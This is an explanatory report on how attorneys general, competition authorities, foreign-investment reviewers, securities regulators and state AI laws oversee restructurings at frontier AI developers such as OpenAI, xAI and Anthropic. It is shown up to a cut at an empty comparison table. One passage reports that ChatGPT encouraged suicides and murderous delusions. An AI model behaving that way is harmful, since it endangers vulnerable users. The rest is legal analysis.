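# Oversight of corporate restructurings at frontier AI developers

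## What is restructured, and who reviews it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A restructuring is any change in the company's legal form, ownership, group structure, or the entity that holds its assets. Three large American developers restructured between October 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a legal form explained below. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, his AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time.

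No single authority reviews restructurings at frontier AI developers. State attorneys general protect charitable property, competition authorities protect competition, securities regulators enforce disclosure to investors, and lenders protect their loans. Each review has its own legal trigger, so one deal can prompt several reviews and another almost none. Most of the rules are older than the AI industry, and legislators did not write them to check whether a company still keeps its promises about dangerous models.

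### The entities inside a developer

Names like "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" are commonly used for a whole group of legal entities. Each entity has its own property, debts and contracts, and one group can combine several legal forms.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors must use its property, known as charitable assets, for the purpose in its charter. Its intended beneficiaries can rarely sue for themselves, so a public official acts on their behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, that official is the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

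A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, lists that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The directors' duty is looser than at a nonprofit, and fewer people can enforce it. Under section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

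The parent's operating subsidiaries typically employ staff and sign contracts. Many are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose members can write most of the internal rules. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to hold one asset or debt, such as a data centre and its loans. Meta used one in October 2025 for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture holds the campus and leases it to Meta, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture.

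What these entities hold matters more than their names. The central asset is the model weights, the numbers that training produces; anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The entities also hold code, researchers' employment contracts, leases on computing power, and cash. The computing contracts can be far larger than the rest. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, compared with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. One of the suppliers, SpaceXAI, is a competitor; Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion on its capacity. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon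 (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

Outsiders often cannot tell which entity holds which asset. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, described the nonprofit's charitable assets as principally its equity stakes in the for-profit business. On that account, the for-profit had the technology and the nonprofit owned part of the for-profit. Yet the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI refers to the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be" (the nonprofit or the public benefit corporation) and names no owner for the weights. Companies outside the group can also hold rights in a model. Microsoft, for example, keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune reported.

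OpenAI has restructured twice. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit and expected donations to pay for the research. By 2018, according to OpenAI, its board had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of computing. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. In 2019 the board created OpenAI, L.P., a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, anything beyond it went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* proposed turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, because large investors wanted conventional equity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the initial proposal would have ended the nonprofit's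 oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different one, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the change on 28 October 2025, on conditions agreed with both attorneys general. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

### The main transactions

That last step was a recapitalization, which replaces one set of ownership interests in a company with another. A recapitalization can change who profits if the company succeeds without moving any models or employees. This one removed the profit caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, and gave every holder ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that at closing the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant, which is a right to more shares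 if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

As part of the 2019 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit transferred "certain assets" to the new capped-profit company within the same group. In return, it received a capped equity stake on top of its claim to the residual profits. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the stake represented fair market value, based on an independent valuation requested by the nonprofit's board. This is the company's own account, written to rebut a petition against it. Transfers within a group are easy to overlook because no new owner appears and the same people may sit on both sides. OpenAI announced the new structure in March 2019, and the filing it cites as its report to the attorney general's office dates from November 2020.

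In a merger or acquisition, one company takes over another. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Reuters' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. It was a triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a subsidiary, the target merges with it, and the buyer pays the target's owners, here in shares. The target's debts stay in the subsidiary. Teslarati's *SpaceX's xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm's length*, which retells a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that SpaceX therefore did not have to repay xAI's borrowings, including at least $12 billion that xAI had inherited from the social network X.

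In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a company's technology and recruits its key staff. The buyer gets much of the benefit of an acquisition without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of the start-up Inflection AI and hired most of its employees, including two founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection remained an independent company with its own shareholders, but it lost most of the people who had built its models.

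A public listing lets anyone buy a company's shares, but it does not necessarily give new shareholders power over the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Holders of its publicly traded stock cannot outvote its founders or the trust that elects most of its board.

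Companies also combine these transactions. SpaceX bought xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) less than four months later, on 20 May, and listed in June. A reviewer who looked at only the acquisition or only the listing would miss that a privately held AI developer had become a subsidiary of a listed rocket company within five months.

### Why legal form matters for safety

A promise binds the entity that made it. Suppose a developer signs an agreement to let a government test each model before release, then transfers the weights to a sister company. The developer is still bound by the agreement but no longer has the model, and the sister company has no duty under the agreement to allow the tests unless it took the agreement over. Because weights are files, transferring them can take less time than drafting the contract that records the transfer.

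OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board, while the public benefit corporation (PBC) runs the business. OpenAI and the California Attorney General therefore agreed that the two entities would sign a contract giving the committee an effective approval right over the PBC's actions on safety and security. That contract would not by itself bind an outside company that later acquired the model weights, and the committee's general mandate covers only OpenAI and the affiliates it controls.

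What happens to a developer's promises depends on the type of transaction. When two Delaware corporations merge, section 259 of the state's General Corporation Law passes the debts and duties of both to the surviving corporation. A buyer of assets generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to, though courts make exceptions. After a sale of shares or a listing, the same company remains bound, but new owners may choose the directors who decide how seriously to take the promise. After a licence-and-hire deal, the original company also remains bound, but it has lost the staff who would have carried out the promise.

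A restructuring can cause a safety commitment to lapse, but if the commitment is a voluntary policy, the developer can usually rewrite it without restructuring. Commitments set by contract, charter or statute are harder to change, and for these it matters most which legal entity is bound.

### The reviewers

The reviewers rely on different laws. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Section 7 of the federal Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examine foreign investments for national security risks. Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a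 company from selling shares to the public before its registration statement takes effect. Creditors rely on their loan contracts and on voidable transfer law, which lets a court undo a transfer meant to hinder creditors, or one that a party made for too little in return while insolvent or short of capital.

| Reviewer | Question | Trigger | Power | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Do charitable assets still serve their purpose, and did the nonprofit get fair terms? | A nonprofit plans to give up assets or control | Object, sue, or negotiate conditions | Depends heavily on the developer's own information; has no charity to protect at most developers |
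| Competition authority | Will the deal weaken competition? | An acquisition above a size threshold, or one the authority picks out | Seek to block the deal, undo it or attach conditions | Safety is outside the test; a licence-and-hire deal may not look like an acquisition |
| Foreign-investment authority | Does a foreign investor gain control or access that threatens national security? | Foreign control, or some smaller foreign stakes in sensitive businesses | Impose conditions; in the US, the president can block or unwind the deal | Purely domestic deals |
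| Securities regulator | Do investors get complete and truthful information? | A public offering, then regular reports | Hold up an offering; sue over false statements | Does not vouch for the prospectus or judge whether the structure is wise |
| Financial auditor | Do the accounts fairly present the company's finances? | Yearly accounts; a listing | Qualify or refuse an opinion | Samples transactions; does not test models |
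| Safety auditor | Do models and procedures meet a stated safety standard? | Usually a contract or the developer's own undertaking, less often a statute | Usually only to report | Sees what the developer chooses to show; may not learn that a model has changed hands |
| Creditor | Will the borrower repay? | A clause in the loan, a default, or a transfer that strips the borrower | Demand early repayment; sue to undo a voidable transfer | Has no stake in safety; a careful structure can avoid the clause |

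The first of these reviewers was mainly responsible for reviewing the OpenAI recapitalization. Delaware's review took just over a year, and its attorney general hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms. She had little precedent to follow. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that the state seldom intervenes at the level of a corporate charter and that such cases usually concern nonprofit hospitals. California's attorney general said he was relying solely on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were accurate. He made his non-objection conditional on OpenAI having left out no material fact, which gives him an argument if someone discovers an omission. The reviews resulted in a set of agreed conditions, and neither attorney general announced a finding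 that OpenAI had broken the law.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI involved no charity for an attorney general to represent. xAI's lenders had a change-of-control clause, which can force early repayment when control of the borrower changes hands, but an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, quoted by Teslarati, saw no realistic possibility that a deal structured this way would trigger a default. NASA, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, all SpaceX customers, have some authority to review mergers for national security, according to Reuters. xAI's investors included state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, but neither SpaceX nor xAI answered when BetaNews asked about a possible CFIUS review (*SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal*, 2026).

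Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, in June 2026 and could go public only once the SEC had completed its review. That review concerns disclosure, and the prospectus carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate. In more than 90 pages of risk factors, Anthropic warned investors that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with too much autonomy. The SEC can penalise a company that misleads investors about such a risk, but securities law gives it no power to make the company build safer models.

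## Working out which reviews a deal triggers

A reviewer's first task is to list every filing and consent that a deal needs before it closes, because authorities can stop a deal most easily before the buyer has the model weights and the staff. The list depends on what the deal transfers, which may be shares, property, licences, employees or voting rights, and not on what the parties call it.

Merger control, the part of competition law that covers acquisitions, applies only if a deal is the right kind of transaction and is large enough. It is hard to tell whether licence-and-hire deals meet the first condition.

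### Merger filings in four jurisdictions

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires the parties to certain acquisitions to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing. The agencies then have typically 30 days, according to FTC guidance, to decide whether to demand more documents in a "second request", which extends the wait. In 2026, a deal needs a filing only if the buyer will end up with shares, assets or interests worth more than $133.9 million, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties does not matter. Between the two figures, one party must have sales or assets of at least $26.8 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*, and the other must have at least roughly ten times that figure. The FTC revises the thresholds every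 year, and a deal that meets these tests may still be exempt.

The British, European Union and German rules differ in what they count as a merger and in whether the parties must file.

| Law | Transactions covered | Size test | Duty to file |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: HSR Act | Buying voting shares, assets or interests in an unincorporated business | Over $133.9 million, with a test of the parties' size up to $535.5 million | Yes, then wait |
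| UK: Enterprise Act 2002, with thresholds in force from January 2025 | Two enterprises "cease to be distinct" by coming under common ownership or control | Target's UK turnover above £100 million; or a combined 25% share of supply that the deal increases, with one party's UK turnover above £10 million; or one party with a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and another with a UK link | No, but the authority can open a case itself |
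| EU: Merger Regulation 139/2004 | A lasting change of control | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two parties above €250 million in the EU, with a lower alternative for sales spread over several member states | Yes, then wait |
| Germany: Competition Act, section 35, with thresholds set in 2021 | Gaining control, a large shareholding, a substantial part of a company's assets, or significant influence | Combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one party above €50 million in Germany and another above €17.5 million; or, in place of the last figure, a price above €400 million and a target with substantial German operations | Yes, then wait |

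Most of these tests measure turnover, so they are poorly suited to young AI companies, which may have valuable models but almost no sales. Germany added its price test for such cases, and the British share-of-supply test can also catch a target with little revenue. The European Commission overhauled its merger guidelines in 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Such guidelines affect how the Commission judges a deal's effects, but the merger regulation sets the thresholds for review.

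### Microsoft's deals with Inflection and OpenAI

The British test is the most flexible of the four. Under the Enterprise Act, an "enterprise" can be just part of a business's activities. Control has three levels: owning a controlling interest, being able to control a company's policy in practice, and being able to influence it materially. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied these definitions to Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection in September 2024. It concluded that the team Microsoft had hired, the team's know-how and the non-exclusive licence together made up at least part of Inflection's business. An enterprise had therefore passed to Microsoft, even though Inflection remained a separate company. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and its models put little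 competitive pressure on Microsoft. It might not clear a deal with the same structure if the target were a stronger competitor.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger in substance, but it had no jurisdiction of its own because Inflection's turnover was below the EU thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina v Commission*, in September 2024, that national authorities cannot refer a deal that they have no power to review themselves. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that hiring Inflection's staff and licensing its technology could together count as an acquisition, but that it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

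In December 2023, the CMA began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it did not own the company. In March 2025, the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019 and still had a high level of influence, but did not control that policy. The CMA took into account changes in January 2025 that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing.

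The CMA added that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was free of competition concerns. The decision covers only the partnership as it stood in March 2025, months before the recapitalization gave Microsoft ordinary stock. The case shows why slowly growing control is hard to review. The CMA generally has four months to act after a merger closes and becomes public, so by 2023 it was far too late to review the step Microsoft had taken in 2019.

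### Nvidia, Groq and the rule against avoidance

American law makes it harder to treat a licence and a team as a business. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the FTC office that runs the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, whatever its price, and that hiring people needs no filing. A deal that consists only of these two parts therefore needs no filing.

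Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made such a deal with Groq in December 2025. Groq designs chips for running AI models and does not train frontier models itself, but a buyer could use the same structure for a frontier developer. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, which Groq can still license to others. It also hired Groq's chief executive, its president and, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*, most of its software engineers and hardware designers. Press reports put the price at $20 billion, but Dubin (2026), in *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math*, notes that Nvidia disclosed $17 billion for the licence and the hires. Even the lower figure is more than twice the roughly $7 billion at which investors had last valued all of Groq.

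The parties made no HSR filing. Whether that was lawful depends partly on 16 CFR 801.90. Under this rule, the agencies disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) is a seller who splits a sale of store companies into five contracts of $12 million each, to close on five successive days.

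The agencies' case against Canon and Toshiba involved a subtler arrangement. In March 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended, and a filing would have taken too long. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options on the ordinary shares. Toshiba transferred the voting shares for a nominal sum to a holding company it had set up for the purpose. Canon then filed, received clearance and exercised the options in December. The agencies alleged that Canon had in effect owned the business since March, because the holding company bore no risk if the business lost value. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

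After that case, FTC staff proposed testing whether the benefit that motivates the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish for quick cash may have been legitimate, but it could get the cash in time only by closing before the review. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would be different. Staff also cited the rule's original explanatory statement, which treats reasons other than avoidance as plainly relevant. Under the staff's test, a licence-and-hire deal is at risk if the buyer chose a licence mainly to get the technology and the engineers without waiting for a review.

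HSF Kramer argues that licence-and-hire deals do not break the rule on their own. In the past cases, one party secretly acted as another's agent, the buyer paid in full before clearance, ownership shifted after clearance, or the parties split up steps that together would have needed a filing. The firm finds none of these features in an ordinary licence-and-hire deal. Its point about split steps is the hardest to answer under the current rules. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor a set of hires needs a filing, and combining them does not change that unless the agencies can show that the buyer really acquired the business.

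The firm accepts that a licence can be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the company that granted it then dissolves, so what happens to the seller afterwards is important evidence. Groq still sells cloud computing and announced in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million, in a round that Nvidia planned to join, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to Nvidia that other companies will find Groq's technology less valuable to license now that the people who would have improved it have left. These accounts are compatible, because Groq may survive as a cloud business while no longer competing with Nvidia in chip design.

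The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after Nvidia's deal with Groq and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, The Indian Express reported in September 2026, citing people with knowledge of the inquiry. They said the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. Nvidia says it "did not acquire Groq" and that Groq remains a separate business.

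Fines for failing to file are small compared with the sums in AI deals. In November 2026 a court entered a consent judgment requiring the medical-device makers Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech to pay a combined $12 million, the largest penalty so far for a missing HSR filing, according to The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Edwards had paid about $117 million for a company, below the $119.5 million filing threshold, and had also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller. The government alleged that some of that investment was part of the payment for the company. Both companies deny breaking the law. The penalty is less than a thousandth of what Nvidia disclosed paying in the Groq deal, so a buyer in a hurry might treat a similar fine as a minor cost.

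### What the American agencies may change

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that his agency had begun to examine whether companies structure licence-and-hire deals to avoid review. In March the FTC and the Justice Department issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). The agencies reported a rise in unreported deals that "have the practical effect of eliminating a market participant" (quoted in Powell, Korn and colleagues, *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification*, 2026). Their examples included licences combined with the hiring of key staff. They asked whether the filing rules should change to cover such deals.

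A request for comment does not change any rules. The agencies would next have to publish a proposal and take comments on it, and Powell and colleagues expect that new rules could take years. By November 2026 the agencies had not published a proposal. A Texas federal court had also struck down an expanded filing form in February, and companies had gone back to the older form. The agencies were still deciding what to do about the expanded one.

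A rule for licence-and-hire deals would be difficult to draft because companies sign non-exclusive licences and recruit from one another all the time. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* warns that a loose definition could lead to a very large number of filings about ordinary business. A workable rule might apply when a licence and the hiring of most of a company's technical staff happen within a few months of each other.

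The agencies may not need a new rule to become stricter. The position on non-exclusive licences is the FTC office's reading of the existing rules, and the office has changed such readings before. Special dividends are one-off payments to shareholders that can reduce the price of a deal. In 2003 the office's guidance said it would not treat them as a way to avoid filing, but FTC staff later withdrew that blanket assurance. The agencies can also challenge a deal under the Clayton Act even if it needed no filing, though they would have to act after the technology and the people have moved.

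### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models, outright for $12.93 billion. Because the deal is a purchase of a company for more than $535.5 million, the parties must file under the HSR Act and wait before closing, unless an exemption applies.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by mid-November 2026, when Pragya's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* reported that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental channel for distributing AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report carried by NDTV that cited two unnamed people. Officials were also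 asking about Nvidia's other acquisitions, its investments and its sales practices. The department is examining the deal, but these inquiries do not show that it has decided to oppose it.

The government can examine Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face before closing, but could examine the Groq deal only after it had taken effect. The Groq deal gives Nvidia less control than owning Hugging Face would, though Nvidia disclosed paying about $4 billion more for the Groq deal.

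American clearance may not be enough for a company that sells worldwide. When Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority approved the purchase on seven conditions, two of them confidential, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. In late 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed to a Senate committee that the company had made a "nonpublic agreement" restricting transfers of critical technology to the United States. It is unclear whether that agreement matches the confidential conditions. A reviewer should ask for all the conditions that foreign authorities attached to a deal, including unpublished ones, since they may limit where the merged company can send technology.

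### Foreign-investment review

Foreign-investment rules depend on who the buyer is and what the target does, and they can apply to deals too small for merger control. In the United States, CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. For businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, it can also review a smaller investment if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. A 3% stake with a right to inspect unreleased models could therefore be more likely to trigger a review than a 9% stake with no such rights.

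Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but the committee's regulations require the parties to file at least 30 days before closing in some cases. One is when a foreign investor gains control of, or special rights in, a company whose technology it would need an export licence to receive. Another is when a fund in which a foreign government holds at least 49% takes at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. A developer with state-backed investors therefore has to trace each fund's ownership. According to Powell and colleagues, the FTC and the Justice Department are considering whether merger filings should also report compliance with CFIUS rules and describe sovereign wealth funds' ties to their governments.

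Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 may reach further into licence-and-hire deals. Buyers must notify the government before they cross 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company doing certain work in AI, and a deal that closes without the required approval is void. The government can also call in asset purchases for review, and the Act defines assets to include ideas, information and techniques of economic value. A buyer gains control of an asset when it acquires a right to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence to model weights could qualify if the weights have a sufficient link to the United Kingdom. The Act applies to both British and foreign buyers, but the government can call in a deal only if it sees a possible risk to national security.

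### Affiliates and new owners under state AI safety laws

State AI safety laws address safety more directly than merger and investment reviews do, but they are mainly disclosure laws and do not require anyone to approve a sale.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Large developers have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

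The deal's structure can change the seller's duties under SB 53. If a corporation with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer, the two become affiliates and the developer counts as a large frontier developer. If the corporation only licenses the model and hires the staff, the developer gains no new affiliate and may stay below the revenue threshold. The buyer counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model itself. SB 53 has no clause transferring the seller's duties to a new owner of the weights, and it requires no filing when a developer's ownership changes. Licensing a new model to an outside buyer might still count as deploying it, since the definition covers making a model available to a third party for use or copying. In that case, the developer would have to publish a report on the model.

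New York's legislature dealt with transfers more directly in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Under that version, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties if the seller kept none of those rights. A non-exclusive licence would not have met this condition, because the licensor keeps its rights. In 2026, lawmakers rewrote much of the act to follow California's law and required large developers to file a disclosure that covers their ownership. Anyone relying on the transfer clause would need to check it against the amended law.

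### A worked example

Suppose that Alder, a large American cloud company, pays $2 billion to Birch, an independent frontier developer in California with yearly sales of $60 million. Alder receives a non-exclusive licence to Birch's weights and code, and hires 150 of its 180 employees. Birch keeps its shareholders and a small chatbot business, with some customers in Britain and very few in Germany. A reviewer could work through the deal in this order:

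1. **List what moves.** Alder receives a licence and people, but no shares. The reviewer checks whether Birch can really license the model to others and has enough staff left to support it.
2. **Check the American filing.** The FTC office's current position means that Alder need not file, despite the $2 billion price. An exclusive licence would normally count as an asset and need a filing. The reviewer also asks why the parties chose a non-exclusive licence, because a wish to skip the waiting period could bring in Rule 801.90.
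3. **Check Britain.** Under the CMA's reasoning on Inflection, the staff and the licence probably form an enterprise. Birch's turnover is too low for the £100 million test, but the deal could qualify if Alder has a 33% share of supply and British turnover above £350 million. Alder need not file, though the CMA could open a case.
4. **Check the EU and Germany.** Birch's sales are far below the EU thresholds. The price exceeds Germany's €400 million test, so the answer there depends on whether Birch has substantial German operations. With so few customers, it probably does not.
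5. **Check foreign investment.** Alder is American, so CFIUS has no foreign buyer to review. If it were foreign, the reviewer would ask whether the staff and technology together amounted to an American business. Britain could call in the licence if the weights have a British link and raise a security concern.
6. **Look for other consents.** Birch's lenders, its earlier licensees or its computing suppliers may have contractual rights to object. If a nonprofit owned Birch, charity law might also require notice to an attorney general.
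7. **Compare duties under AI safety laws.** Birch remains a frontier developer in California after losing most of its staff. Alder has a frontier developer's duties only if it has trained a frontier model of its own.

On these facts, a team that can build frontier models could change employers for $2 billion without a mandatory merger or foreign-investment filing in any of these jurisdictions. Only the CMA could realistically open a merger review, and doing so would be at its discretion.

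Other restructurings fall outside these reviews. Moving weights between two wholly owned subsidiaries normally requires no merger filing, because the same parent controls the weights before and after the move. Hiring a few researchers without also licensing their employer's technology is ordinary recruitment, and a small domestic investment with no special rights usually falls below every threshold.

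## Reviewing a transfer of charitable assets

Charity law matters whenever a nonprofit gives up property or control, even if the other party is its own subsidiary. It can therefore apply to changes within a single corporate group, which merger control normally does not cover. In OpenAI's recapitalization of October 2025, no outside buyer took over the business. The nonprofit gave up its power to manage the company and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, and received shares, a warrant and governance rights. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to decide whether to oppose that exchange.

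### The attorneys general's powers

California's charity supervision act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code, makes the attorney general responsible for holding charities to their articles of incorporation. The attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, require people to produce documents and answer questions under oath (section 12588), and go to court to enforce the act (section 12591). OpenAI's articles set the standard, because they irrevocably dedicate the nonprofit's assets to its charitable purpose. That purpose is to benefit all of humanity, which is broad enough to leave much room for argument about what serves it.

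Delaware law sets the duties of the nonprofit's directors, while California's authority rests on OpenAI's operations and assets in the state. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to act and raised the question of which state's law should govern. OpenAI declined to argue the point in its reply of 15 May, citing its cooperation with both states' attorneys general. The final documents refer to Delaware law for the directors' duties but do not otherwise settle the question.

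An attorney general who opposed OpenAI's plan would have had to sue, because neither office had the kind of approval power that California's attorney general has over nonprofit hospitals. The threat of a suit still gave them leverage, since OpenAI told California that recent investors had made their funding conditional on a prompt restructuring. Under section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells or transfers a material part of its assets. The petitioners compared OpenAI to the health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, and OpenAI replied that those cases relied on statutes that do not apply to it.

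### From the first letter to the non-objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's restructuring plan. On 6 December, a deputy to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI as part of an ongoing investigation. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025), the deputy asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the nonprofit, what the restructuring would involve and what the assets were worth. He set a deadline of 8 January 2025. The same questions would suit any transfer of charitable assets. Reviewers need answers to the first two before they can address the third, because they must know which assets are being transferred to value them.

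Jennings had her own adviser, the bank Moelis, so she did not have to rely on a valuation OpenAI had commissioned. Competitors and campaigners sent arguments to the two offices. Meta urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Markup cites. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a rival developer, asked California for relator status, which lets a private person bring a charity case with the attorney general's permission.

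California refused Musk's request in April 2025. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Bonta's office did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest. OpenAI informed the federal court hearing Musk's own lawsuit of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The refusal settled who could act for the public in a charity case but left open whether OpenAI's plan was lawful, and Bonta's investigation continued.

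By September the talks had widened to cover OpenAI's products. Both attorneys general wrote to the board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, quotes them as writing that OpenAI's charitable mission requires it to deploy AI safely, and that both offices would enforce that requirement. This argument gave them a reason to negotiate about product safety in a review of charitable assets.

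OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. California's memorandum of understanding is dated 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection on 28 October, the day the deal closed. The offices could respond within about two weeks only because they had spent the previous year investigating and negotiating. A regulator that had waited for the notice would have had little time to obtain documents, let alone hire a bank.

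### The 2024 plan and the final structure

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a separate charity with projects in health care, education and science. According to Fortune, former employees warned that both attorneys general would lose their oversight, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer run anything that could endanger the public.

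The final structure gives the nonprofit more power than the 2024 plan would have, but less than it had before. The table draws on the comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The fourth row concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

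| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
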